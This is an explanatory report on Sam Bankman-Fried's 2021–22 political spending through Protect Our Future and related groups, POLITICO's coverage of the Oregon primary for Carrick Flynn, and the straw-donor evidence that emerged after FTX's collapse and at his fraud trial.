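# POLITICO's reporting on Sam Bankman-Fried's political spending and its links to AI safety

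## Who was Sam Bankman-Fried, and how was his political money organised?

In 2022 POLITICO, a news organisation that covers American politics and policy, reported on political groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. Most of the groups said their purpose was pandemic prevention. Bankman-Fried was also a leading donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, POLITICO reported on the movement's influence on AI policy in Washington. How closely that influence is connected to the 2022 spending depends partly on who gave the money and what it was for.

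Bankman-Fried was born in 1992 and grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, the son of two Stanford law professors. He studied at MIT, traded at the firm Jane Street, worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism and then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, according to Jewish Insider's July 2021 profile, *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising*. He later started FTX, a marketplace where customers deposited money to buy, sell and hold cryptocurrencies. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2022). A biography on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, puts his peak wealth at an estimated $26.5 billion. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

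### The ideas behind the giving

In 2012, William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then an MIT undergraduate, and made the case for "earning to give" (Fortune, 2022). The idea is that someone who can earn a great deal may do more good by taking a lucrative job and donating the income than by working for a charity. A trader who gives away $500,000 a year can pay several charity workers' salaries, whereas the same person in a charity job fills one post that another applicant might have filled almost as well. Bankman-Fried said he gave about half his Jane Street salary to animal-welfare organisations and groups building the effective altruism movement. His path was not unusual. *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (Tiku, 2022) described how effective altruists had steered students at elite universities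 towards finance for more than a decade.

Longtermism is the view, held by many effective altruists, that protecting humanity's long-term future is a leading moral priority. Supporters argue that if humanity lasts for many thousands of years, far more people will live in the future than the roughly eight billion alive now. If the future could hold a trillion lives, reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save a billion lives in expectation, more than any ordinary charity could hope to save. Critics reply that nobody can measure such small changes in probability, and that a big enough guess about the number of future lives will outweigh any good that people can observe.

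Someone who accepts the arithmetic looks for events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation. Pandemics rank high because a pathogen designed in a laboratory could be deadlier and more contagious than a natural one. Advanced AI ranks high because people might be unable to stop a system more capable than themselves if it pursued goals its makers never intended. The same philosophy therefore gives a donor a reason to fund both causes, but money for one was not necessarily money for the other. According to the EA Forum biography, Bankman-Fried pledged to eventually give all his wealth to longtermist causes. His political money went through different channels from his charitable giving, for which he had separate bodies. Fortune (2022) named these as the FTX Foundation, the FTX Future Fund and a family foundation, Building a Stronger Future.

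### Four ways to put money into American politics

US law sets different limits and disclosure rules for political donations depending on where the money goes. Political committees disclose their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The dollar limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution Limits for 2021–2022* and from a fact sheet by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, *2021-2022 Federal Contribution Limits* (2021).

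| Channel | Most an individual could give, 2021–22 | Are donors public? | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to a candidate | $2,900 per election | Yes, above $200 | Run the campaign |
| Traditional PAC (political action committee) | $5,000 a year | Yes, above $200 | Give limited sums to candidates |
| Super PAC | No limit | Yes, above $200 | Spend without limit on elections, but not give to candidates or coordinate with them |
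| Lobbying nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | No limit | Generally not | Lobby freely; electoral work may not be its main activity |

Contribution limits apply separately to primary and general elections, so a donor could give one candidate at most $5,800 over the whole cycle (Political Law Briefing, 2021). A billionaire who wants to spend millions on a single race therefore needs a super PAC, which buys its own advertisements. Money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign is called an "independent expenditure". The campaign does not control this spending, and the super PAC must name its funders. Donors who want privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. When such a nonprofit spends on elections or passes money to a super PAC, voters may see only the nonprofit's name, and reporters call this "dark money".

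Two of the groups below were technically hybrid PACs, or "Carey committees". A hybrid PAC keeps two bank accounts, one under super PAC rules, which allow unlimited donations, and one under traditional PAC rules. Both groups used the super PAC account almost exclusively, and the press usually called them super PACs.

### From lobbying Congress to backing candidates

Jewish Insider reported that Bankman-Fried made his first political donation less than two months before the 2020 election and gave $5.6 million within eight weeks. Of that, $5 million went to Future Forward USA, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden. He had also been involved in Mind the Gap, a donor network that his mother, Barbara Fried, ran and that tried to measure how much each dollar improved the Democrats' chances.

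Bankman-Fried's first political project with a policy goal was Guarding Against Pandemics, which dates from July 2020, according to the EA Forum. The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* identified its director as his younger brother Gabe, a former congressional staff member who had also advised Democratic donors. Sam provided the early money. The group was a 501(c)(4) and presented itself as non-partisan. Its tax return, reproduced by the data site Intellispect, gave its mission as advocating "for public investments to prevent the next pandemic". In the summer of 2021, it pressed Congress to include $30 billion for pandemic prevention in President Biden's spending legislation and planned to spend at least $128,000 on television and digital advertising around Washington.

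Guarding Against Pandemics also hired well-connected lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists thirteen people on one engagement, including a former senior adviser to Nancy Pelosi and a former chief of staff of the House Republican Conference. The six bills in that record, none of them an AI bill, include the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a proposed moratorium on some virus research, and several large spending measures.

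Theodore Schleifer of the news outlet Puck reported in May 2022, in an article that Election Law Blog excerpted at length, that the 2021 budget bill contained nothing close to the $30 billion. Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the bill itself, and the brothers and their advisers moved to what Schleifer called "Plans B and C". One was to bypass Washington with a California ballot initiative on pandemic prevention, to which Guarding Against Pandemics gave $12 million. The philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and a separate source of effective altruist money, added $9.5 million. The other plan was to elect a few members of Congress who would make pandemics their top priority.

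Bankman-Fried told Schleifer that nobody in Congress opposed pandemic preparedness, but that it failed because "the default for everything is inaction". Lobbying works poorly against such indifference, because a legislator can agree with the lobbyist and still work on something else. A member who had campaigned on the issue might give it more attention. Primaries in safe seats were the cheapest place to elect such members. In these seats one party nearly always wins the general election, so its primary in effect chooses the representative. Fewer people vote in the primary and the candidates often have little money, so a few million dollars of advertising has more effect. The plan's weakness is that advertising can help a candidate win without interesting voters in the donor's cause, and a few new members cannot pass a budget in a House of 435.

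### Protect Our Future

The vehicle for this plan was Protect Our Future, a political action committee that registered with the FEC in January 2022. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had been a strategist at Guarding Against Pandemics, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC*. The two organisations were legally separate, but Protect Our Future considered Guarding Against Pandemics' endorsements of candidates when deciding where to spend. Schleifer counted 20 such endorsements by May.

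By 21 July the committee had made $21.3 million of independent expenditures, all in Democratic House primaries. Only two outside groups had spent more in the cycle by then. It spent about half on Carrick Flynn, who lost his primary in Oregon. The committee also supported Lucy McBath in Georgia, Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, who all won their primaries. Its spokesman said pandemic prevention was the common theme, while several opponents of its candidates pointed to the cryptocurrency fortune that paid for the advertisements.

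Published accounts differ on how much of the money was Bankman-Fried's. FactCheck.org's profile gave a total of $28 million by 30 June 2022, with $23 million from him and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. In August the Los Angeles Times, in a passage that TaxProf Blog quoted, credited him with $27 million of the $28 million. One gift accounts for the difference. OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam*, a list of his donations drawn from FEC data, has four payments to Protect Our Future in 2022:

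- $9 million on 4 February
- $4 million on 15 March
- $10 million on 14 April
- $4 million on 13 June

The $23 million figure excludes the June payment, but the $28 million total includes it. In its filing for June, the committee reported receiving $4 million that month and about $28.19 million since January (FEC, 2022). The larger figure for Bankman-Fried's contributions is therefore correct, which makes him the source of roughly 95 per cent of the committee's money.

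The committee raised hardly anything after that. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*, which republishes the committee's FEC reports, lists final 2022 totals of $28,530,613 raised and $28,196,146 spent. The FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), filed in December 2022, shows that only $5,000 of the year's receipts went into the account from which the committee could have given directly to candidates, and it gave them nothing. The committee put $24.2 million into independent expenditures and $3.9 million into other payments, such as consultants' fees and a $200,000 contribution, made two days after the general election, to VoteVets, a group that backs Democratic veterans. The committee formally continued to exist after FTX's collapse, and it reported $350,114 in the bank during the 2025–26 election cycle, according to ProPublica's page for that cycle.

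### The Republican committee and the crypto committee

American Dream Federal Action was the Republican counterpart. Ryan Salame, co-chief executive of the FTX subsidiary FTX Digital Markets, started it in the spring of 2022 with $4 million. The Block's *FTX exec launches new Republican PAC with $4 million donation* (2022) credited POLITICO's Stephanie Murray with breaking the news. Salame, too, named pandemic preparedness as his priority, alongside economic and national security. FactCheck.org's *American Dream Federal Action* reported that, as of 31 August, he was the only individual donor and the committee had spent about $12.6 million supporting 15 Republicans for the House and Senate, 13 of whom reached the general election. ProPublica's *American Dream Federal Action* lists final totals of $15,001,813 raised and $14,721,190 spent. On paper, the committee and its money were Salame's,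 and Bankman-Fried does not appear among its donors.

GMI PAC was a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, and its stated aim did not mention pandemics. Its initials came from the traders' slang "gonna make it". It supported politicians of both parties whom it considered friendly to new financial technology. CoinDesk (2022) listed the hedge fund SkyBridge, the venture fund Multicoin, the data company Messari and FTX among its backers. Salame sat on the board with Daniel Matuszewski, co-founder of the investment firm CMS Holdings, as The Business of Business reported. GMI PAC bought no advertisements itself. It was the main funder of two super PACs that did, Web3 Forward and Crypto Innovation, according to The Block's *FTX-funded PACs plan flurry of ads in lead-up to midterm elections* (2022).

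Bankman-Fried gave GMI PAC $2 million in January 2022 and Salame gave $1.5 million. The figures in ProPublica's *Gmi Pac, Inc* add up to about $12.9 million raised over 2021 and 2022, so the two men supplied a little over a quarter. FTX was one large donor among several to GMI PAC, whereas Protect Our Future would barely have existed without Bankman-Fried. He was openly funding crypto lobbying and candidates focused on pandemic prevention in the same months. That made it hard for outsiders to trust that his support for those candidates was really about pandemics, though it does not establish his motive.

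### The totals

Bankman-Fried reported $39.9 million in political contributions for 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call's *FTX leaders' political donations topped $1M weeks before bankruptcy* (2023). He was the second-largest individual donor to the Democrats, behind the financier George Soros with about $128 million, in an OpenSecrets ranking cited by Fortune (2022). Protect Our Future received about 70 per cent of the $38.8 million in larger donations that OpenSecrets lists for him. House Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC with no special interest in pandemics, received the next largest sum, $6 million. FTX executives together gave more than $70 million, including Salame's $23 million, mainly for Republicans, and smaller gifts from colleagues, according to Business Insider's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried donated $40 million to political campaigns* (2022). By Roll Call's count, more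 than 40 per cent of the Congress that took office in January 2023 had benefited from direct contributions or super PAC spending.

These sums were very large for House primaries but small for American politics as a whole. Groups and parties made $2.25 billion in independent expenditures in the 2021–22 cycle (FEC, 2023), and Protect Our Future accounted for about one per cent of that.

These election totals exclude the budget of Guarding Against Pandemics, which was larger than that of any of the committees. The nonprofit took in about $22.7 million in 2021, according to tax-return data on the site Siviq, and $23.7 million in 2022, after which its income stopped. It also had a traditional PAC, which raised only $299,570 in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Guarding Against Pandemics Pac*. Because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose its donors, public filings don't show how much of the nonprofit's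 $46 million came from Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2024) reported that he later admitted he had probably given tens of millions of dollars to Republicans without disclosing it. The $39.9 million in disclosed giving is therefore a minimum, and its strongly Democratic slant reflects only the part he disclosed.

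## What did POLITICO report before FTX collapsed?

POLITICO covered Bankman-Fried's political spending from April to October 2022, while FTX still appeared to be thriving. Much of the coverage concerned one Democratic primary in Oregon, which also provides the best evidence of what he wanted from his spending.

### The $14 million from Prime Trust

Sam Sutton and Zach Montellaro reported for POLITICO that Protect Our Future's first quarterly report, filed on 15 April, listed $14 million from Prime Trust LLC, a financial technology company in Nevada. A Prime Trust spokesperson then contacted POLITICO to say that the money was not the company's, according to the opening of the follow-up article, which Election Law Blog reproduced.

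Prime Trust was a custodian, a company that holds clients' money and pays it out on their instructions. The recipient of such a payment sees a transfer from the custodian. Protect Our Future listed Prime Trust as the donor instead of the two people who owned the money. Anyone searching FEC records for Bankman-Fried would have missed the gifts, and anyone who found the entry would have seen a single corporate donor.

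The committee filed corrected versions on 19 and 20 April, according to ProPublica's list of its filings, *Protect Our Future PAC*. The 20 April version, published by the FEC, lists $13 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh. Both men gave an address in Nassau, the Bahamas. The committee noted that it had confirmed their US citizenship, which mattered because foreign nationals may not give money to influence American elections.

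OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, had already named Bankman-Fried as the committee's backer on 11 April, four days before the faulty report. POLITICO put the size of his gifts and Singh's part in them on the record within days. Whether anyone meant to hide the donors is unknown. A treasurer could have made the faulty entry either to conceal them or by simply copying the sender's name from a bank transfer.

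### Carrick Flynn and the effective altruists

In May, Ian Ward wrote in POLITICO's magazine about Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon's 6th congressional district. Ward presented the campaign as part of a wider move by effective altruists into policy. He noted that Flynn had researched AI, and that Open Philanthropy had made grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies AI and other technologies. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. POLITICO had thus linked effective altruism with AI policy six months before FTX collapsed, but the grants it described came from Moskovitz's fortune, not Bankman-Fried's.

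Other records support Ward's picture of Flynn as a candidate from inside the movement. In his *Financial Disclosure Report* (2022), Flynn listed $43,347.50 from Open Philanthropy in the previous year for contract work on pandemic prevention. He announced his candidacy on 1 February. Four days later the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantmaking endorsed him in a personal capacity in a post to fellow effective altruists, *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (ASB, 2022). ASB described Flynn as the first person to run for Congress on a platform of preventing pandemics, and argued that smaller donors could make a large difference because gifts to candidates were capped. No cap applied to Bankman-Fried's first $9 million, which had reached Protect Our Future the day before the post.

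In *Carrick Flynn Says He’s No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), Flynn told the Portland newspaper Willamette Week that he had never been in contact with Sam Bankman-Fried but had known Gabe since at least 2019. Asked whether he and Gabe had discussed a run for Congress, he said he had talked to "basically everyone" beforehand. He called the way campaigns raise money "a bad system", though he thought groups that looked for candidates who already shared their aims were at the better end of it.

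AI was part of Flynn's background but not a main theme of his campaign. EA Forum's *Carrick Flynn* lists fixing Congress, building a green economy and preventing pandemics among the issues he ran on. The closest he came to campaigning on AI, in OPB's description, was stressing his experience advising the federal government on subjects such as technology and disaster preparedness.

### The Oregon primary

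Oregon gained the 6th district after the 2020 census. It covered an area south-west of Portland that included the state capital, Salem. The seat leaned Democratic and had no incumbent, so the primary fit the Bankman-Fried brothers' strategy. Nine Democrats ran. Michigan Public (2022) reported that about 21 per cent of residents were Latino, the highest share of any district in the state, and that the race had raised questions about who should represent them. Andrea Salinas, a Latina state legislator, eventually won.

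Protect Our Future began advertising for Flynn on 22 February with about $1.4 million of television and digital ads, and had spent nearly $5 million by 11 April. OPB reported that some of the ads praised his support for seniors and his commitment to public service. A viewer could have seen those ads without learning that pandemics were the reason for the spending. Two weeks later, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district* (2022) reported that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending that year.

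House Majority PAC, the super PAC associated with then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also backed Flynn in April. The PAC works to elect Democrats over Republicans and rarely takes sides in a contested Democratic primary. Six of Flynn's rivals issued a joint protest on 12 April, which the East Oregonian covered in *Democratic rivals say Oregon’s new congressional district is not for sale*. OpenSecrets records show that Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million on 4 April, which the rivals did not yet know.

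The order of events makes an exchange look plausible, though nobody has produced evidence of one. Willamette Week's *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon’s Congressional Swing Districts* (2022) instead suggested that Bankman-Fried's hint of spending up to $1 billion had persuaded Pelosi to help Flynn, but he didn't make that remark publicly until late May, after the primary. If the prospect of money influenced House Majority PAC, that influence must have come from the April gift or something he said in private.

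A third group, a new super PAC called Justice Unites Us, spent $846,000 on Flynn. Its stated purpose was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but Flynn is white. POLITICO reported on 18 April that the group had avoided naming its donors before Oregon's 17 May primary by waiting until April to start spending. Its first donor report was not due until 20 May.

When Justice Unites Us filed its report, it named the wrong donor, Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy organisation in Washington that denied any knowledge of the gift. After Willamette Week questioned both organisations for *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022), Justice Unites Us amended its filing on 24 May to name Protect Our Future and called the mistake a "typo". That is possible, since the East Oregonian had confused the same two names in April. Protect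 Our Future was the only donor to Justice Unites Us, and its own report to the FEC for April shows that it paid the group $896,581 on 1 April.

The same reporting calendar kept some of Bankman-Fried's larger gifts from public view until after the primary. He gave Protect Our Future $10 million in April, one day before the committee filed its quarterly report, and the committee did not disclose the gift until 20 May. Five days before the primary, Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022) reported that FEC records showed $15 million from him to two super PACs. By then he had given $31 million to three super PACs. Oregonians knew that a cryptocurrency billionaire was paying for Flynn's advertisements, but less than half of his super PAC giving that year was on the public record.

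#### How much did outside groups spend on Flynn?

POLITICO's figures for the support Flynn received range from over $10 million to $14 million. FEC data account for most of the difference. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* separates the committee's ads for Flynn from those against Salinas, and ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race* gives House Majority PAC's spending in the primary. Justice Unites Us is not listed on that page, so its figure below comes from Willamette Week.

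| Spending in the primary | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC, for Flynn | $939,477 |
| Justice Unites Us, for Flynn | $846,000 |
| **Total** | **about $13.2 million** |

"Over $10 million" is right for Protect Our Future's advertisements supporting Flynn. Including its advertisements against Salinas, the committee spent $11.4 million on the race, which Willamette Week reported as a record for a single PAC backing a candidate in a House primary. Protect Our Future's money, including its gift to Justice Unites Us, paid for about $12.2 million of spending. House Majority PAC's spending brings the total to $13.2 million. A figure of $14 million is too high for outside support alone, but about right if it includes the $1.1 million that Flynn's campaign raised.

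Protect Our Future bought negative advertisements in only one race that year, against Salinas. It started them on 11 May, six days before the vote, with $514,550 of television time.

Salinas won by about 18 points, with 26,101 votes to Flynn's 13,052. Outside groups had spent about $1,009 for each of Flynn's votes, or about $801 counting only Protect Our Future's advertisements supporting him. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, backed Salinas and spent just over $1 million in the primary, or about $39 for each of her votes.

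Spending per vote doesn't measure the advertising's effect, because some people would have voted for Flynn anyway. The money may well have won him votes, since he was a newcomer and still finished second of nine. It may also have lost him some, because its source became an issue in the campaign. Flynn, the first candidate to make preventing pandemics his platform, lost to a well-known state legislator even though his supporters had outspent hers many times over.

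### Pandemics or cryptocurrency?

POLITICO's summer profile of Bankman-Fried, "How the Newest Megadonor Wants to Change Washington", examined how his political operation chose its candidates. Those seeking its support filled in a questionnaire that asked only about pandemics, and Bankman-Fried's side denied having a cryptocurrency agenda. Sceptics, including Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign manager, Faiz Shakir, could point to choices of candidate that seemed at odds with that denial. These included the endorsement of Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman friendly to the cryptocurrency industry, and the spending for Shontel Brown, an Ohio congresswoman whose challenger, Nina Turner, had co-chaired Sanders's campaign.

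Other reporters were asking the same question. The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022) put Protect Our Future among the committees that took crypto money but campaigned on something else, rather than those that openly backed pro-crypto candidates. The Intercept (2022) was more suspicious and discussed the donations alongside Bankman-Fried's purchases of struggling crypto companies, at a time when Congress was deciding how to regulate the industry. Ray La Raja, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought it was probably no coincidence that the committee was supporting establishment candidates at that time. His comment appears in *Protect Our Future’s Crypto Politics*, an EA Forum post that collected evidence for a crypto motive, so some effective altruists evidently had doubts too.

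The spending on Flynn is the hardest for the sceptics to explain. Protect Our Future spent 47 per cent of its advertising money on his race. He had worked on pandemic prevention before the group was founded, and a leading funder in that field vouched for him. Someone trying to buy favourable crypto laws would have had little reason to spend $11 million on a political unknown in a nine-way primary rather than on sitting members of the committees that write those laws.

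The purpose of the other half of the money is harder to determine. ProPublica's data show that Protect Our Future advertised for 17 other candidates, at an average of about $756,000 each. The endorsement of Torres is weak evidence about what the money was for, because the committee bought no advertisements for him. It spent $1,010,178 on advertising for Brown, all of it dated 12 April, three weeks before her primary. She was the incumbent, and much of the party's leadership supported her. Her case fits La Raja's description of establishment candidates, and it would also fit a donor who wanted influential allies on pandemic funding.

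Maxwell Frost, who was running for an open seat in Florida, announced a "crypto-advisory council" for his campaign. New York magazine, in a passage that the EA Forum post quotes, reported that Protect Our Future spent nearly $1 million to help him, almost all of it after that announcement. The timing is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the committee generally bought advertisements in the last weeks before a primary. It began spending on Frost on 26 July, four weeks before Florida voted, and on Jared Moskowitz, another Florida Democrat, a week later. It would probably have paid for Frost's advertisements in those weeks with or without a council, though the council could still have helped him win the committee's support in the first place.

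The questionnaire is good evidence of what the operation asked candidates to commit to, but weaker evidence of what Bankman-Fried hoped to gain. A donor can benefit from a politician's gratitude without asking about cryptocurrency, and the winners would know who had paid for their advertisements and how he had made his fortune. For example, in another Oregon primary, Web3 Forward, one of the super PACs that GMI PAC funded, bought television time for Val Hoyle even though she had taken no public position on crypto regulation. Her campaign manager told Willamette Week that the campaign had to watch the advertisement to find out whom it supported.

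Bankman-Fried's gift to GMI PAC made outsiders suspicious, but it also gave him a way to promote crypto openly, so he had less need to disguise that aim as pandemic prevention. On the evidence available before the collapse, pandemic prevention was a real motive and the main one in Oregon. His crypto interests may have influenced some of his other choices, and the goodwill could help those interests whatever his reasons were.

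### The billion-dollar remark

A week after Flynn's defeat, Bankman-Fried told the podcast *What's Your Problem* that his spending on the 2024 presidential race would probably exceed $100 million, and he named $1 billion as a "soft ceiling". Newsio's *FTX’s Sam Bankman-Fried regrets ‘dumb quote’ about giving $1 billion* (2022) traced the $1 billion figure to that interview. No individual had ever spent that much on an American election, and the figure kept coming up through the summer.

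He withdrew it in October, telling POLITICO's Morning Money newsletter that it had been a "dumb quote", according to CoinDesk (2022). He said political spending has diminishing returns, because once a campaign has given voters its message, "there's just not a whole lot more you can do". The Oregon primary was good evidence for this, since doubling the advertising for a candidate voters have already seen many times is unlikely to double the votes.

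By then he had stopped paying for advertisements in House races through Protect Our Future. Its last purchase was on 19 August, for a primary in New York, and it spent nothing on Salinas's general election campaign. Willamette Week, citing Slate, reported at the end of October that national Democrats were spending in places where they had expected Bankman-Fried to pay. In the 6th district alone, House Majority PAC and the party's congressional campaign committee together spent $3.3 million on the general election.

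In October, Bankman-Fried's retreat could be explained innocently as a donor learning from an expensive election loss. That explanation seemed less certain after FTX filed for bankruptcy four weeks later.

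## What did the collapse do to effective altruism's standing in Washington?

FTX's collapse ended Bankman-Fried's political operation within weeks, and his donations became evidence in a fraud case. The collapse's effect on effective altruism's reputation in Washington is harder to establish, because most of the record concerns his money rather than the movement.

### From bankruptcy to the Supreme Court

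The trouble started at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which held most of its assets in cryptocurrency. According to the appeals court opinion that upheld his conviction, Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021, but only by about $10 billion the following June, after prices crashed (Parker, 2026, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*). Alameda's lenders recalled some of their loans, and Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' deposits.

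On 2 November 2022 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company could not pay them all. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the day Bankman-Fried lost his post as chief executive.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York wrote in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) that Alameda had taken the deposits in two ways. FTX told customers to wire dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent from those accounts. FTX's software also let Alameda withdraw far more than it had deposited, through a $65 billion credit line. If an ordinary customer had run up such a debt, FTX would have automatically sold their holdings.

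A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November 2023 of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors asked for 40 to 50 years in prison. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and would have covered what he owed. Some of them did well. The newsletter writer Molly White noted that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic helped repay customers. The appeals court rejected his argument on 12 June 2026. It held that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

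Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the same week (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). President Trump had said in January that he did not plan to grant one (The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the forfeiture, which he called an unconstitutional fine (Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

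### Customer money and borrowed names

Witnesses at the trial traced the political money to FTX's customers. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried moved customer deposits there and that Alameda passed some of the money to his political lobbying organisation, which donated it to congressional candidates and political committees. Nishad Singh, the engineer listed in FEC records as the source of $1 million for Protect Our Future, said he had signed "blank checks" that helped conceal where donations came from. Both were cooperating with prosecutors, which gave them a reason to help the prosecution, but Parker observed that Bankman-Fried did not meaningfully contest the evidence on appeal.

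Singh was a straw donor, someone who gives another person's money in their own name, which American law forbids. According to the *Superseding Indictment* (2023) on which Bankman-Fried was tried, Alameda wired money from an account containing customer deposits to an executive's personal bank account. The executive then made the donation, and the public record showed only the executive's name.

Donating in colleagues' names helped Bankman-Fried in two ways. Each extra name brought its own contribution limits, so three people could give a candidate $17,400 over the 2022 cycle instead of the $5,800 allowed to one. Super PACs have no such limits, but a borrowed name kept his donations to them secret. He may have wanted secrecy because, according to an earlier indictment quoted by Roll Call, he did not want to seem a "left-leaning partisan" or to be openly linked with Republican candidates. One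 colleague therefore gave to the left and another to the right.

The colleague on the right was probably Ryan Salame, according to Fortune (2023). Salame pleaded guilty in September 2023 to a campaign-finance offence and to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, as Blockworks' *Government asks for 5-7 years for former FTX exec Ryan Salame* reported. American Dream Federal Action's filings name him and not Bankman-Fried as a donor, but his plea changes how to read them. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried directed Salame's Republican giving and that Alameda paid for it.

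Prosecutors put the total at more than $100 million, a figure Fortune traced to an internal Alameda spreadsheet of political contributions. FTX executives had publicly reported a little over $70 million. Some of the difference may be the undisclosed donations to Republicans that Bankman-Fried later admitted making.

### The charge that never reached the jury

Bankman-Fried never stood trial on a separate campaign-finance count. His first indictment, issued in December 2022 while he was in the Bahamas, included one, but a country that extradites a suspect can limit the trial to the charges it has approved. In July 2023 the Bahamian authorities told American prosecutors that they had not approved this charge, because it was missing from the warrant (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutors then dropped it. Blockworks' *US prosecutors drop campaign finance charges against SBF* quotes their letter, which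 cited "treaty obligations to The Bahamas".

In August, prosecutors brought the donations back into the case with a new indictment, which described them as one of the things Bankman-Fried had paid for with stolen money. None of its seven counts was a campaign-finance offence, although Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians* reported that he "once again faces campaign finance charges". The jury could therefore hear about the donations while deciding whether he had committed fraud, without having to decide whether he had broken election law.

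Singh and Salame both admitted campaign-finance offences, so there is little doubt that the straw donations happened. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said his unlawful donations to more than 300 politicians and groups were "believed to be the largest-ever campaign finance offense". No jury has returned a verdict on that claim.

The verdict also leaves his motive for donating open, because jurors could decide whether he took customers' money by deceit without agreeing on why he gave it away. In the August indictment, prosecutors wrote that he had funded the donations "to seek to influence cryptocurrency regulation", and they did not mention any interest in pandemics. That motive is plausible for gifts to politicians with power over crypto laws, but it explains much less well why he spent $11 million on Carrick Flynn.

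### Getting the money back

Politicians began giving up Bankman-Fried's money within days of the bankruptcy. Becca Balint, who had just won Vermont's House seat, said by mid-November that she would give a $2,900 contribution from him to charity. Jesús "Chuy" García, a Chicago congressman on the committee that handles crypto legislation, also began to give up money he had received. Little of POLITICO's reporting on this is easy to find, but its Illinois newsletter covered García's case on 14 December 2022 under the heading "García's crypto conundrum". That month, the Democratic Party's three national campaign committees said they would set aside more than $1 million in total.

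In February 2023 FTX's new management wrote to politicians and committees asking them to return donations by the end of the month. It warned that recipients who had given the money to charity might still have to repay it. A bankrupt company's new managers can try to recover money that it gave away while it could not pay its debts, since that money should have gone to its creditors. Prosecutors also targeted the political contributions in their efforts to recover Bankman-Fried's assets, according to CoinDesk (2024).

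Candidates could not refund most of the money because they had never held it. Super PACs that supported them had spent it on advertisements. Balint could give away $2,900, but she had no control over the $1.1 million that Singh had also given to the LGBTQ Victory Fund, which backed her. Protect Our Future had spent almost everything it raised. A politician could therefore announce that they had given up every dollar from Bankman-Fried and still owe part of their victory to his money.

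### The end of the pandemic lobby

Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down from Guarding Against Pandemics after the collapse, and its income dried up. Prosecutors later wrote in their sentencing memorandum, in a passage that HackerNoon republished, that Sam's contributions to the group "were paid for with customers' funds routed through Alameda", and cited two trial exhibits. They dismissed his philanthropy generally as "charity with other people's money".

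Pandemic prevention fared better after the collapse than Guarding Against Pandemics did. In December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, Congress included the PREVENT Pandemics Act, one of the bills the group had lobbied on, in its annual spending law. The bill was already well advanced, so its passage is only weak evidence that the scandal had not tainted pandemic prevention. Congress did not provide the $30 billion the group had originally wanted, but it had not done so while FTX was thriving either. The cause clearly lost a lobby with more than $20 million a year and a donor willing to spend as much again on elections.

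### Did the damage reach the movement?

Effective altruists lost their largest source of election money, which is the best evidence that the collapse harmed the movement. The loss does not show that officials stopped listening to them, however, and FTX's bankruptcy did not affect Open Philanthropy's money, which came from other donors.

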